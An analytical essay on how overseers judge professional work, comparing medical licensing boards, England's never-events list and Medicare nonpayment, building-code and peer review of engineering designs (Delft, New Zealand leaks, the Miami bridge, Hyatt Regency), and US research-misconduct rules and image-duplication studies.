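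When a board doesn't discipline a doctor whose hospital did, it may have investigated and decided the hospital was too harsh, or it may never have known about the hospital's action. Hospitals must recheck the register every two years, but federal law doesn't require boards to check it at all. For $2.50 per doctor a year, a board can receive an alert within 24 hours of any new report, but in 2023, 32 boards had not signed up any doctors. A surgeon who loses his position at one hospital can therefore keep a clean licence while he looks for work at another. The figures also exclude any doctor whose hospital got him to leave without a formal decision, because the hospital had nothing to report.

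Boards can fail to act on even a well-informed warning. In 2010 an oncology nurse told Michigan's board that Farid Fata, a cancer doctor, was harming patients with drugs they didn't need. A year later the state wrote to her that it had found no wrongdoing. Fata had been deliberately diagnosing cancer in people who did not have it and giving them chemotherapy so he could bill their insurers. He continued for two more years, until his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit and federal investigators shut down his practice. He is serving a 45-year sentence.

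McIntosh and colleagues cite a study of 280 cases of egregious wrongdoing by doctors. In at least a fifth of them, somebody had ignored a report, and nearly all the doctors had offended repeatedly. Boards are sometimes lenient even with the kind of misconduct they supposedly prefer to punish. At least 17 patients accused Philip Leonard, a Texas neurologist, of sexual misconduct. A jury acquitted him in the one case that went to trial, and in 2004 the Texas board barred him from treating women for ten years but let him keep his licence. Its former president said the board could not afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid a costly appeal. Leonard went back to treating women in 2014, faced a new accusation from a male patient the next year and lost his licence in 2018.

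## Never events and other bright-line rules

The former president of the Texas board partly attributed its leniency towards Philip Leonard to the cost of expert witnesses. A *bright-line rule* requires fewer expert witnesses because an overseer can establish a breach from plain facts, with little expert judgment. The best-known examples in medicine are *never events*, listed incidents that a health authority considers wholly preventable, such as surgery on the wrong body part. Lists of never events are cheap to apply and hard to dispute, but they cover a tiny part of the harm that patients suffer. England is replacing its list because hospitals have no reliable way to prevent most of the incidents they report under it.

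### Deciding before or after the fact

A speed limit and a duty to drive with reasonable care both aim to prevent crashes, but the first is a rule and the second is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard requires when it judges what someone has done. Negligence law is a standard. Nobody could tell Loretta Day's surgeon in advance whether removing both lobes of her thyroid would count as careful, and a jury decided that later.

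Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to study the problem and anticipate the cases. Standards usually cost more to apply, because each new case needs its own inquiry. A rule is therefore worth writing if it will apply often enough:

cases needed = extra cost of writing the rule / saving per case

If a rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard and saves $20,000 in expert fees per case, it recovers the extra cost after 50 cases. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires. A theatre nurse knows before an operation that no swab may stay inside the patient, but a surgeon choosing between two procedures can only guess what a jury would think.

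Like a complicated tax code, a bright-line rule settles everything in advance, but it is also simple, so it fits some cases badly. A speed limit prohibits speeding along an empty road to get a dying passenger to hospital, but permits driving at exactly the limit in thick fog. Similarly, a rule against operating on the wrong body part does not cover a surgeon who removes the correct kidney with appalling technique. Prescriptive building rules and the bans on fabrication and plagiarism in science also miss anything they do not list.

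### A swab and a feeding tube

England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced its list of never events in 2009. NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework* defines them as incidents that are "wholly preventable" because national guidance provides "strong systemic protective barriers" that every provider should already have in place. One such barrier is a syringe connector that fits only the right kind of line, so nobody can inject a drug by the wrong route. NHS England's *Provisional publication of Never Events reported as occurring for April 2025* (2025) calls even one never event a "red flag" about an organisation's safety systems, and NHS England expects the organisation to investigate.

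A forgotten swab is probably the clearest example. Surgeons use swabs to soak up blood, and staff count them before and after the operation. If a scan for abdominal pain finds one inside the patient a month later, people who know nothing about surgery can see that something went wrong, whether the patient recovers or dies. Many American courts let jurors infer negligence from a forgotten swab without expert testimony. In contrast, doctors reviewing hospital records for negligence agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

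But the rule establishes only that a swab was left in the patient. A team can follow the procedure and wrongly believe that every swab is out. *Risk Factors for Retained Instruments and Sponges after Surgery* (Gawande, Studdert and colleagues, 2003) found that when an object was left behind after a final count, staff had recorded the count as correct in 88% of cases.

Preventing harm from misplaced feeding tubes also depends on a check by staff. A nasogastric tube carries food through the nose to the stomach, but it can end up in a lung, where the food could kill the patient. Before the first feed, staff test the acidity of fluid drawn up through the tube or check an X-ray against four criteria. NHS England (2026) provisionally counted 16 misplaced tubes in the year to March 2026. In eight, somebody misread the X-ray, and there was no sign that they had used the four criteria. In six, the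 notes did not clearly describe the checks. In the other two, the acidity test apparently gave a misleading result, so the staff may have followed the guidance exactly.

Unlike negligence law, then, the list condemns an outcome, however careful the staff were.

Even plain facts leave some room for disagreement. Hospitals reported 416 never events for that year through the older of two national reporting systems, and NHS England thought 13 (3%) did not fit the definition. Of the 61 that hospitals recorded on the newer system in the following count, NHS England (2026) rejected 19 (31%). Hospitals had only recently begun to report never events there directly, so the high share may reflect unfamiliar forms more than real disputes about what happened.

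### Medicare stops paying

The term "never event" comes from the United States. Kenneth Kizer popularised it in 2001, when he led the National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of healthcare quality. In 2002 the Forum published a list of 27 "serious reportable events", which included wrong-site surgery, objects left inside patients, and the discharge of a baby to the wrong person. American definitions describe the events as largely preventable, which is more cautious than the English definition.

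Mehtsun, Ibrahim and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical never events in the United States*, searched the federal register of malpractice payments for four kinds of event: objects left inside a patient, surgery on the wrong site, surgery on the wrong patient, and the wrong procedure. They found 9,744 paid claims between 1990 and 2010, totaling $1.3 billion. The patient died in 6.6% of the cases and suffered permanent injury in 32.9%. After allowing for events that never led to a payment, they estimated that about 4,000 occurred each year. The paid claims average only about 490 a year, so most of that estimate depends on an assumption about how often these events lead to a payment.

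The public insurer Medicare also has its own list, with a financial penalty attached. Medicare pays hospitals a set amount for each stay, depending on the patient's diagnoses, and a complication can move the stay into a better-paid category. Since October 2008, a listed condition no longer raises the payment if the patient acquired it in hospital. In 2009 Medicare also stopped paying at all for operations that were the wrong procedure or were performed on the wrong patient or body part.

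Medicare's list includes objects left inside patients and transfusions of incompatible blood, but also much less clear-cut events such as falls, severe pressure sores and infections from catheters. For instance, a clinician has to judge whether a patient already had the infection when she arrived.

Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012) tested the policy in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*. They used infection counts that 398 hospitals had collected for surveillance, which should be more reliable than billing records. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the catheters that deliver drugs into large veins, were falling by 4.8% a quarter before the policy and by 4.7% a quarter afterwards. The policy had no detectable effect on urinary infections from catheters either.

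Waters, Daniels and colleagues (2015) reached a more favourable result in *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions*, using data from 1,381 hospitals. They found that the trend in both kinds of infection improved by about 10% after the policy began, with no significant change for falls or pressure sores. They suggested that nonpayment works where hospitals have good evidence about how to prevent the condition. That is plausible, but many hospitals were running infection-control campaigns in the same years, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of the policy from that of the campaigns.

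Hospitals lost hardly any money under the policy, which is one reason to expect a small effect. Meddings, Reichert and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired, Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infection*, examined bills from Michigan hospitals. In 2009 the policy reduced payment for 25 of 781,343 stays. Hospitals described only 2.6% of hospital-acquired urinary infections as catheter-related, although surveillance studies attribute most such infections to catheters.

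Hospitals rarely used the code for hospital-acquired catheter infections, but this doesn't seem to have been a response to the penalty. The share of stays billed with the code was 0.09% in 2007, before the policy, and 0.14% in 2009. Medicare can apply the penalty only if a doctor records that the infection came from the catheter and a clerk enters the right code. The hospital employs the clerk and loses money when the infection is coded correctly.

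### Weak barriers in England

In 2018 the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services, questioned whether the events on the English list were wholly preventable. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which investigates the causes of accidents and is now called the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), raised the same doubt in 2021. It analysed ten of its own investigations, covering seven kinds of never event, and concluded that the barriers against these events were too weak for them to meet the definition.

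NHS England (2024) then sorted the barriers by strength. The strongest is removing the hazard. The next two are replacing it with something less dangerous and redesigning the equipment or surroundings so that the mistake is hard to make. Only these three count as strong, systemic barriers. Checklists, training and second checks by a colleague are weaker because people forget them or do them badly, and general advice is weakest.

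Applying that classification to the latest full-year figures gives the following result:

| Never events in England, April 2025 to March 2026 | Count | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-site surgery | 166 | Staff checks |
| Object left in the patient | 121 | Staff checks |
| Wrong implant | 50 | Staff checks |
| Misplaced feeding tubes, incompatible blood, oral drugs given by injection, insulin given with the wrong device | 55 | Staff checks |
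| All other kinds | 11 | Removal, replacement or redesign |
| Total | 403 | |

About 97% of the year's "wholly preventable" events were therefore of types that NHS England no longer considers wholly preventable. The table alone does not prove that strong barriers work better, because hospitals have far more opportunities to leave a swab inside a patient than to trap someone in a bed rail.

Better evidence comes from tracking a single hazard over time. Hospital wards often had outlets for medical air next to those for oxygen, and staff sometimes connected a patient who needed oxygen to the air supply. After national safety alerts in 2016 and 2021, hospitals had to discard nearly all their air flowmeters and cap the outlets they no longer needed. Reported misconnections fell from 50 in 2018–19 to 8 in 2022–23. Events with weaker barriers were on the same list and triggered the same investigations,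 but their numbers stayed roughly flat. NHS England reasonably attributes the fall in misconnections to the removal of the flowmeters rather than to the listing of the event.

Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, wrote in June 2026 that the number of never events had "barely budged over a decade". Totals from different years are not fully comparable because the list has changed. NHS England removed wrong tooth extraction in April 2021 because patients' teeth vary in number and position, often after earlier dental work, and dentists had no safeguard strong enough to prevent every mistake. Hospitals still report these incidents, but not as never events.

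According to NHS England's *Evolving our approach to patient safety*, the public often takes the label "never event" to mean the worst kind of incident, although most never events cause no long-term harm. The label can also expose staff to intense scrutiny from their employer and regulators after an event that the recommended checks could not have ruled out.

### The 2024 consultation

Between February and May 2024, NHS England asked the public and the health service to choose between four options for the Never Events framework. *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework* reports 864 responses. Eight percent wanted no change, 18% wanted to abolish the framework, and 26% wanted to keep only the events with strong barriers. The largest group, 48%, wanted a new system that did not require every event to be wholly preventable.

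Shortening the list would make the definition true, but on the 2025–26 figures it would have left 11 events in England and excluded every swab left inside a patient and every operation on the wrong leg. Some supporters may not have realised this. Of the 109 people who commented in favour of the shorter list, 10 said they would support it only if it kept events from their own specialty, but it would have excluded the events they had in mind.

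Both official critics also moved away from that option, even though it matched their earlier recommendations. HSSIB now prefers abolition and argues that even strong barriers may not make an event wholly preventable. The Care Quality Commission prefers a new system, provided it drops the stigma attached to the name. It points out that other dangerous industries can automate most of their barriers and keep people as a last line of defence, whereas healthcare depends on people throughout.

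The consultation is a poor measure of what patients want. Only 52 responses came from people who identified as members of the public or as patient safety partners, who represent patients within the NHS. Nearly all the other individuals worked in health or social care, so many of them had a personal interest in how harshly the system treats mistakes. Still, the patients and members of the public who replied also favoured a new system, as did the Patients Association and another patients' charity, AvMA.

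NHS England published the results in September 2025 and chose the new system. In its *Never Events framework*, it promised a "discovery phase" to test alternatives and aimed to finish it within six months. The count for April to June 2026, which recorded 93 never events, still mentioned only the discovery phase. The old framework remains in force until a replacement is ready, and writers on patient safety still treated its definition as current in November 2026.

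### What the list leaves out

The 403 never events are a tiny share of the mistakes that staff report. NHS England's *Quarter 2 2025/26*, *Quarter 3 2025/26* (2026) and *Quarter 4 2025/26* (2026) together record about 2.44 million safety incidents between July 2025 and March 2026. Hospitals reported 301 never events in those nine months, about one for every 8,100 incidents.

Most incidents do little or no physical harm, so it is fairer to compare never events with the serious ones. Staff graded 23,169 incidents in those months as causing severe harm or death. Even if every never event had been that serious, the list would have covered only 1.3% of these incidents. Reporting is largely voluntary and the grades are rough, but no plausible correction for these problems would bring the list close to covering most serious harm.

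An overseer who relied on never events would know very little about a hospital's surgery. Most hospitals report only a few a year, so the difference between a hospital with two and one with five could easily be luck. A hospital could also have none even if its surgeons performed the correct operations poorly. In September 2026, HSSIB opened an investigation, *Improving surgical safety through reporting, monitoring and learning* (2026), into how the health service monitors surgical safety, noting that early signs of trouble have often been difficult to identify.

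### Why keep a list at all?

The best argument for a list of never events is that it removes the usual excuses. A surgeon whose patient bleeds to death can often truthfully say that bleeding is a known risk of the operation. Desai (2026), in *With checklists and beyond*, observes that doctors mention bleeding and infection when asking for consent to surgery, but could not put on the form that they occasionally leave a swab behind. She calls never events "indefensible" and sees the name as a statement of what patients may expect, not necessarily of what hospitals can always deliver.

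Desai goes too far in saying that patients' circumstances have no effect on the risk. Gawande and colleagues found that 33% of patients with an object left inside them had undergone emergency surgery, compared with 7% of similar patients without one. Desai's main point still holds, though, because an emergency helps explain how the team lost track of a swab but doesn't make it acceptable to leave one behind.

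Accountability was also the main concern of those who wanted to keep the present framework. A hospital can spend years disputing a reviewer's opinion that its surgeons are mediocre, but not a scan that shows a swab left inside a patient. Some members of NHS England's focus groups added that managers use the list of never events to get money for equipment and safety projects, which they might not get if they could cite only an expert's general misgivings.

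Much of the trouble with England's list of never events comes from requiring the events on it to be both easy to recognise and preventable. A forgotten swab is useful to an overseer without surgical training because it is easy to recognise. Deciding whether the hospital could have prevented it requires evidence about swab counts, staffing and the design of operating theatres. The 2009 framework assumed that any listed event could have been prevented, so staff who had followed every instruction could come under suspicion. If the replacement drops that assumption, a forgotten swab can still trigger an investigation every time, and the investigators will be free to find that nobody was careless.

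## Building codes and the review of engineering designs

Building officials have relied on bright-line rules for much longer than hospitals have. A *prescriptive code* specifies materials and dimensions, so an official can check a drawing against it without being able to design the building. Many countries now also allow *performance-based design*, in which the designer departs from those rules and uses analysis to show that the building meets a stated safety goal. Officials often have to approve this analysis without being able to follow it.

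### Checking a drawing

Steel hoops around the vertical bars of a concrete column help hold it together in an earthquake. Suppose a code limits the gap between hoops to half the column's depth. If a drawing shows a column 60 centimetres deep with hoops every 40 centimetres, the official can reject it just by measuring the gap. She doesn't have to know how the column would fail, because whoever wrote the rule has already worked that out. Meacham (2022), in *Reimagining the ICC Performance Code*, gives beam and column sizes and the distance people must walk to an exit as typical subjects for such rules.

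A building can pass every check of this kind and still be dangerous. The architecture faculty building at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands met the local fire rules for existing buildings. On the morning of 13 May 2008, a fire started in a coffee machine on the sixth floor and quickly spread to the eleventh, and part of the building collapsed that afternoon. *Enhancing Building Fire Safety Performance by Reducing Miscommunication and Misconceptions* (Park, Meacham and colleagues, 2014) explains how the design helped the fire spread. A strip of wall 2.05 metres high separated each row of windows from the row above, which would have satisfied the main American code too. But the windows were 4.95 metres tall, and the flames from them reached more than seven metres, past the strip. Inside, simulations suggest that the combustible acoustic panels on the ceiling acted as an extra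 burner.

Any official who measured that strip of wall would have passed it. Each rule deals with one feature of a building, but the Delft fire depended on how several features combined.

### How long people have to get out

Performance-based design is meant to deal with such combinations. For fire, the owner and the official first agree on a goal, such as that everyone can leave before conditions become deadly. The designer chooses scenarios, which are the fires the building must be designed for, and uses a model to predict how each would develop. Acceptance criteria turn the goal into numbers, such as a limit on how hot or smoky the air may get at head height. A safety margin allows for errors in any of these steps.

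Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hall holds 600 people. Detectors take 60 seconds to raise the alarm, people take another 90 seconds to start moving, and the exits let out four people a second:

time needed = 60 + 90 + 600/4 = 300 seconds

The designer and the official have agreed that the time available must be at least 1.5 times the time needed, which makes 450 seconds. To estimate the time available, the designer assumes that the fire's heat output grows with the square of time, and that the hall becomes deadly when the output reaches some level Q:

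Q = αt², so t = √(Q/α)

Here α describes how fast the fire grows. With a value suited to wooden chairs, the model gives 480 seconds, and the design passes.

If the owner installs upholstered seats instead, and α is four times as large, the fire reaches Q in half the time. People then have 240 seconds to get out but still need 300. At 240 seconds, people have been moving through the exits for 90 seconds and 360 have left, so 240 are still inside.

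A smaller change can also make the design fail. If the seats stay wooden but people take 150 seconds to start moving instead of 90, they need 360 seconds to get out. Everyone still escapes in the model, but the required time rises to 540 seconds, which is too long.

The official can check this arithmetic in a minute. But the verdict also depends on what the owner will put in the hall ten years from now and how long a crowd will ignore an alarm, which are much harder to know.

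### A refusal in San Diego

An official who can't judge an analysis can decline to consider it. In 2004 the Seattle firm Magnusson Klemencic Associates was designing a 460-foot building in San Diego, where the code required anything over 240 feet to have two systems for resisting sideways forces, such as a concrete core and a stiff frame. The firm saw no "real rationale" for the height limit and hoped to show by analysis that one system was enough, which would save the developer $4 to $5 per square foot, or at least $2 million on a building of 500,000 square feet. In a letter of 5 May, quoted in ENR's *Doing 'Real' Engineering Often Means No Easy Stamp of Approval*, the city official recommended against the design and added, "we suggest the designers follow code-prescribed methods".

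The official could see that the design broke a rule, but that alone didn't show the building would be unsafe. Refusing was also safer for the official. Officials face questions if an unusual tower they approved collapses, but they are rarely blamed when a cheaper tower goes unbuilt. A chief building inspector in San Francisco told ENR that unfamiliar designs are scary for engineers, who are liable for them, and "even scarier for civil servants". If every official reasoned this way, the 240-foot rule would stay in force whether or not anyone could justify it.

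### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's officials made the opposite mistake and approved too much. Builders used to follow prescriptive local bylaws that varied by area. A new Building Act, fully in force from January 1993, introduced a national code that set out what a building had to achieve. Designers could follow an official "cook-book" solution, which councils had to accept. They could also propose an alternative, which a council could approve if it was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the design met the code.

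By 2002 many new homes were letting in rain, and the government's building authority ordered an inquiry. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) describes apartment blocks and expensive houses in a Mediterranean style, with flush plastered walls and no eaves. Many lacked proper flashings, the strips that keep water out of joints. Water that got behind the sealed cladding could not easily dry out, and in some buildings large parts of the timber frame had rotted within two years. Nobody knew how common this was. A private firm's inspections of 287 houses suggested that about 60% let in too much water, but the firm also did repairs, and some critics thought its sample unrepresentative.

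Hunn and colleagues concluded that it had become too easy to get an alternative cladding approved. Councils did not have the skills to assess every new product, so they relied on producers' statements and product appraisals. The Grenfell Tower fire in London later showed that such documents are only as reliable as the tests behind them. The law did not require anyone to inspect a wall before the cladding went on. Some councils judged their staff by how many approvals they issued and how quickly.

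Officials also focused on what was easiest to check. The authority's guidance gave detailed solutions and criteria for structure but was vague about moisture and durability. People found the vague parts so hard to apply that they tended to "shy away" from them and focused on structure instead. So when a code mixes clear and vague requirements, officials may neglect the vague ones even if those prevent more damage.

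The code's goals were also partly at fault. In an addendum two months later, Hunn and colleagues pointed out that the moisture clause aimed only to protect people from illness and injury, and they thought it should also have covered occupants' comfort and the building's durability. A performance code can therefore fail to prevent a harm that its goals leave out.

In Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister*, the minister responsible, George Hawkins, called it good news that nobody had yet found a leak in a building that complied with the code. That absence of leaks is nearly true by definition, because a wall that lets in enough water to rot its frame has hardly met a code that requires buildings to stay sound. Hawkins added that the real difficulty was determining when buildings comply, which is most of an overseer's job.

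More prescriptive codes had not prevented similar leaks elsewhere, so it would be wrong to blame the performance code alone. Over half of the 800 apartment complexes built in Vancouver between 1980 and 1995 leaked, and Canada reorganised its national code around stated objectives only in 2005. North Carolina responded to its own leaks by requiring a drainage system behind this type of cladding. In New Zealand, the large housing companies that used standard designs and well-tried details generally avoided the problem.

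Hunn and colleagues still thought the Act fundamentally sound, and most of the people they interviewed did not want the old bylaws back. They recommended keeping the performance code but writing more prescriptive solutions for moisture and durability. *Weathertightness*, from BRANZ, the country's building research organisation, reports that leaks still occur in houses less than ten years old, despite changes to the rules since the mid-2000s.

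### Hiring another engineer to check

An official who doesn't want to refuse a design or take it on trust can require another engineer to review it. *In Name Only* (Searer, Paret and Freeman, 2008) described such review as almost universal for performance-based earthquake design. Most local authorities have staff who can check a design against prescriptive rules, but few have the people or software to check a complicated simulation, so for those simulations the peer reviewer may be the only person protecting the public.

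Searer and his co-authors, who were consulting engineers, described five cases from their own experience that show how peer review can fail. We can't estimate how often it fails from five chosen cases.

In one case, an owner wanted to add four storeys to an eight-storey concrete building from the early 1970s, and the law then required the whole building to meet the current code. The owner's engineer ran a simulation and claimed that the old frame complied without strengthening. Two respected reviewers agreed after seeing only the engineer's summaries of the results. The model had left out thick, low walls between the columns, which shorten the part of each column that can bend and are a well-known cause of collapse in earthquakes. The original drawings also showed reinforcing hoops spaced more than half the column's depth apart. An ordinary plan checker could have found this by measuring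 the drawings with a ruler, but the reviewers were apparently concentrating on the simulation. The errors were found only because an outside party paid for another study.

In another case, an engineer got a permit for two five-storey buildings by demonstrating a model on a laptop at the building department. The design lacked much of the reinforcement the code required. When contractors and other engineers raised doubts during construction, the owner hired three reviewers. The designer refused to share the model and insisted that nobody could check such a sophisticated design by hand, but the reviewers checked the main forces with an ordinary spreadsheet.

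Who picks the reviewer matters a great deal. One city hired a reviewer who found that a proposed repair to an earthquake-damaged building fell short of a local ordinance. The owner demanded a second opinion. The city offered to choose from three engineers named by the owner, but the owner named only one, who had close professional ties to the designer, and the city gave in. The second reviewer found nothing wrong, and the city had agreed to accept that finding.

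Conflicts of interest can also make a review too strict. In one case, an insurer was paying to repair and strengthen two 14-storey buildings, and the estimated cost rose from at most $20 million to more than $140 million, over twice the price of two new buildings. A reviewer who objected was off the panel soon afterwards. Another reviewer's university department received hundreds of thousands of dollars to run tests for the project.

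Searer and colleagues argue that when a review replaces the official's own check, the local authority should hire, instruct and pay the reviewer, even if the owner ultimately bears the cost. They also want reviewers to have the designer's computer model and to make rough calculations of their own. Clients increasingly limit a review to one component to save money. A reviewer who is allowed to see only a column, and not the analysis of the whole building, can't tell whether the designer has underestimated the load on that column.

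### The bridge in Miami

On 15 March 2018, a 174-foot concrete footbridge under construction at Florida International University collapsed onto a busy road, killing six people. Florida required an independent firm to review the design because of its unusual form, although it was not a performance-based design of the kind described above. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, recounts the history of that review in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

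The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had planned for one of its own offices to do the check. After the state insisted on an outside firm, FIGG asked for bids. Louis Berger bid $110,000 and warned that a lower fee might mean less effort, while two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000. The next day FIGG told Louis Berger that the fee would be $61,000 for the same work. Louis Berger accepted and cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven.

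Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and did not analyse the stages of construction or the joints, one of which later failed. The engineer told investigators that the original suggestion had included a study of the joints, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money for it. Louis Berger still signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans met state and federal requirements.

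Louis Berger was not qualified for this type of work. The state had turned down its application in 2013, but the state's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified. FIGG did not ask for the official letter of qualification and the state did not look at its own records, though neither check required any knowledge of bridges.

The NTSB concluded that FIGG's calculation errors were the probable cause of the collapse and that the inadequate review contributed. FIGG disputed this. According to Construction Dive, it hired Wiss, Janney, Elstner Associates, where Searer and his co-authors had worked, and said the firm had traced the collapse to the way the builder made the joint. The builder had not deliberately roughened the concrete surface at the joint, but the NTSB still attributed the collapse to the design.

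The bridge also gave a warning that an untrained person could have seen. Engineers often accept cracks of up to 0.4 millimetres in reinforced concrete. The cracks at this joint were more than 40 times as wide, roughly the width of a finger, and the designer, the builder, the university and the state all knew about them. FIGG decided to tighten the steel rods inside the diagonal support that met the deck there, probably to clamp the joint together. But the support sloped at only about 32 degrees, so the rods pushed the joint sideways harder than they pressed it down:

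sideways push / clamping force = cos 32° / sin 32° ≈ 1.6

The pedestrian bridge at Florida International University fell in 2018, just after workers had tightened steel rods inside it. Nobody had closed the road below, and no independent engineer had reviewed the plan to tighten the rods. A rule requiring the road to close once cracks reached a certain width could have saved lives, even if nobody understood why the joint was cracking.

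The NTSB recommended that Florida require reviewers to check the forces at every joint in such bridges and to submit the letter that proves they are qualified. An official can enforce both rules by confirming that the submission includes the required pages. These rules should catch a repeat of this failure, though the next unusual bridge may have a different weak point.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

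Licensing also lets the authorities hold an individual engineer responsible for the design. The best-known American case came after two suspended walkways collapsed into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on 17 July 1981. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal agency that investigated, counted 113 dead and 186 injured.

In the original design, steel rods hung from the roof and ran through the fourth-floor walkway down to the second-floor one, supporting each walkway separately. The steel fabricator had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one. The change doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The original design would have given those connections only about 60% of the strength the city's code required, and the change reduced that to 31%. The Bureau concluded that the walkways could barely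 carry their own weight from the day they went up.

The project engineer, Daniel Duncan, approved the change without doing the necessary calculations and assured the architect that it was safe. His superior, Jack Gillum, had put his professional seal on the structural drawings without making sure that anyone had reviewed the crucial one. They could have found the mistake when the lobby roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid their firm to recheck all the steel in the lobby. They checked only the roof but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

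Missouri's licensing board revoked both engineers' licences and their firm's certificate. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the state's court of appeals upheld the decision. The court accepted a definition of gross negligence as conscious indifference to a professional duty, the test that Missouri also uses for doctors.

The engineers argued that their profession customarily left such connections to the fabricator. The Missouri Court of Appeals called custom irrelevant, although a similar argument has protected many doctors. Under state law, an engineer who seals any of the plans is responsible for the whole project unless he disclaims particular documents in writing. The court added that this law and the building code made expert testimony about accepted engineering practice unnecessary, and it treated the code's strength requirement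 as a bright-line rule.

In the court's view, the engineers breached their duty when the defective design went into the building, so they could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen. The third-floor walkway, which did not fall, had a "high probability" of failing during the building's life. But the board did not file its complaint until more than two years after the collapse, and the hearing took 27 days.

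Duncan's main failure was a missing calculation, and even a modestly skilled reviewer can catch that kind of fault by asking to see the calculation. An official can use a professional seal to identify whom to hold responsible if the calculation is missing. The seal is much weaker evidence that anyone did the work, since Louis Berger's letters in Miami also carried one.

### Old rules and new designs

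Prescriptive rules would have been a useful safeguard in several of these cases, but they also preserve old mistakes. The International Code Council's *Fire Protection/Safety Engineers Roundtable Discussion* observes that American codes grew up in reaction to particular events, and that nobody really knows how safe a building that follows them is overall. This makes alternatives hard to approve, because American designers who depart from the code often have to show that their design is equivalent to one that follows it, and they can't do so convincingly if nobody knows how safe the ordinary design is.

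Reviewers can also fault a sound building for breaking a rule. In the last of Searer and colleagues' cases, the designers of an 18-storey student residence followed the prescriptive rules except where analysis supported a departure and an independent panel agreed. Years later, during a lawsuit over water leaks, a consultant noticed that a small part of the foundation slab had less steel than the code required. The consultant proposed massive braces around the outside of the building or, failing that, filling the ground floor with concrete. Other engineers later showed that the missing steel made no difference to the building's overall performance.

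Those designers' approach is probably the best model in any of these cases. If every exception to the rules needs its own justification, reviewers know where to concentrate, and any feature without one still has to pass the ordinary check. The widely spaced hoops in the eight-storey building would have failed that check. The method helps less with a design like the Miami bridge, which was so unusual that the ordinary rules did not cover its most important features.

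American reformers have been trying to make performance codes easier to check. The International Code Council, which publishes the most widely used American building code, completed a separate performance code in 2000, but few places adopted it. After surveys, discussions and a workshop with engineers, officials and others, Meacham recommended in 2022 that the Council write a new one. Many participants wanted more numerical criteria, clearly linked to the methods designers may use to show they have met them.

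They also supported peer review for safety matters, so long as local authorities didn't have to pay for it. The arrangement Searer and colleagues propose would meet that condition, because the owner can reimburse the authority without having a say in who does the review. A rule about who pays would not be enough on its own. In Miami, the builder paid for the review, but the designer chose the reviewer and set the fee.

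## Scientists: misconduct rules, peer review and courts

Misconduct rules hold scientists to a minimum standard of honesty, while funders and journals also have to rank scientists' work because they can fund or publish only some of it. Peers often disagree about the ranking, and sometimes about failures too. They agree much more when a failure is visible on the page, such as the same photograph used for two different experiments. Judges apply a different minimum standard when they decide whether an expert witness's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony.

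### Fabrication, falsification and plagiarism

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the misconduct rules for most federally funded medical research. Its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking someone else's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit.

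The definition excludes honest error and differences of opinion. An institution must also show that the scientist departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The standard of proof is only the balance of probabilities. A chemist who carelessly mislabels a sample and publishes a false result has not committed misconduct, even if other laboratories waste years on it. Running a hopeless experiment and reporting it truthfully is not misconduct either. A misconduct investigator can therefore mostly avoid judging competence, unlike a court in a negligence case, but has to work out what the scientist knew or intended.

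The 2024 revision, the first since 2005, applies to allegations that institutions receive from January 2026. It kept the basic definition of misconduct but defined recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A laboratory head who ignores repeated warnings that a student is inventing data could now fit that description. Several commenters on the draft wanted examples to separate reckless supervision from careless supervision, but the final definition has none. HHS also dropped a proposed definition of honest error after most commenters on it called it unnecessary. The new text excludes reuse of one's own words and authorship disputes from plagiarism.

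Another change is that an allegation now counts only if someone brings it directly to an official at the institution or HHS. The law firm Hinckley Allen, in *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations*, thinks this is probably a response to the sharp rise in accusations on social media and PubPeer, a website where people criticise published papers. A university may therefore have no duty to act on a detailed and correct online criticism until someone sends it to one of these officials.

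### One picture, two experiments

In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) looked for duplicated images, a kind of false data that anyone can see. They examined 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. All the papers mentioned Western blots, a laboratory test that shows proteins as dark bands in a photograph. Bik checked every paper's images by eye, and a paper was counted as having inappropriate duplication only if Casadevall and Fang both agreed with her.

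Bik and colleagues found 782 papers (3.8%) that used the same image, or part of it, to represent different things. In 230 of these the image was a plain copy, which could easily be a mistake. In 356, one copy was shifted, rotated or reversed, and 196 had signs of alteration, such as a band pasted in twice. They thought at least half the papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation, though they could not establish intent.

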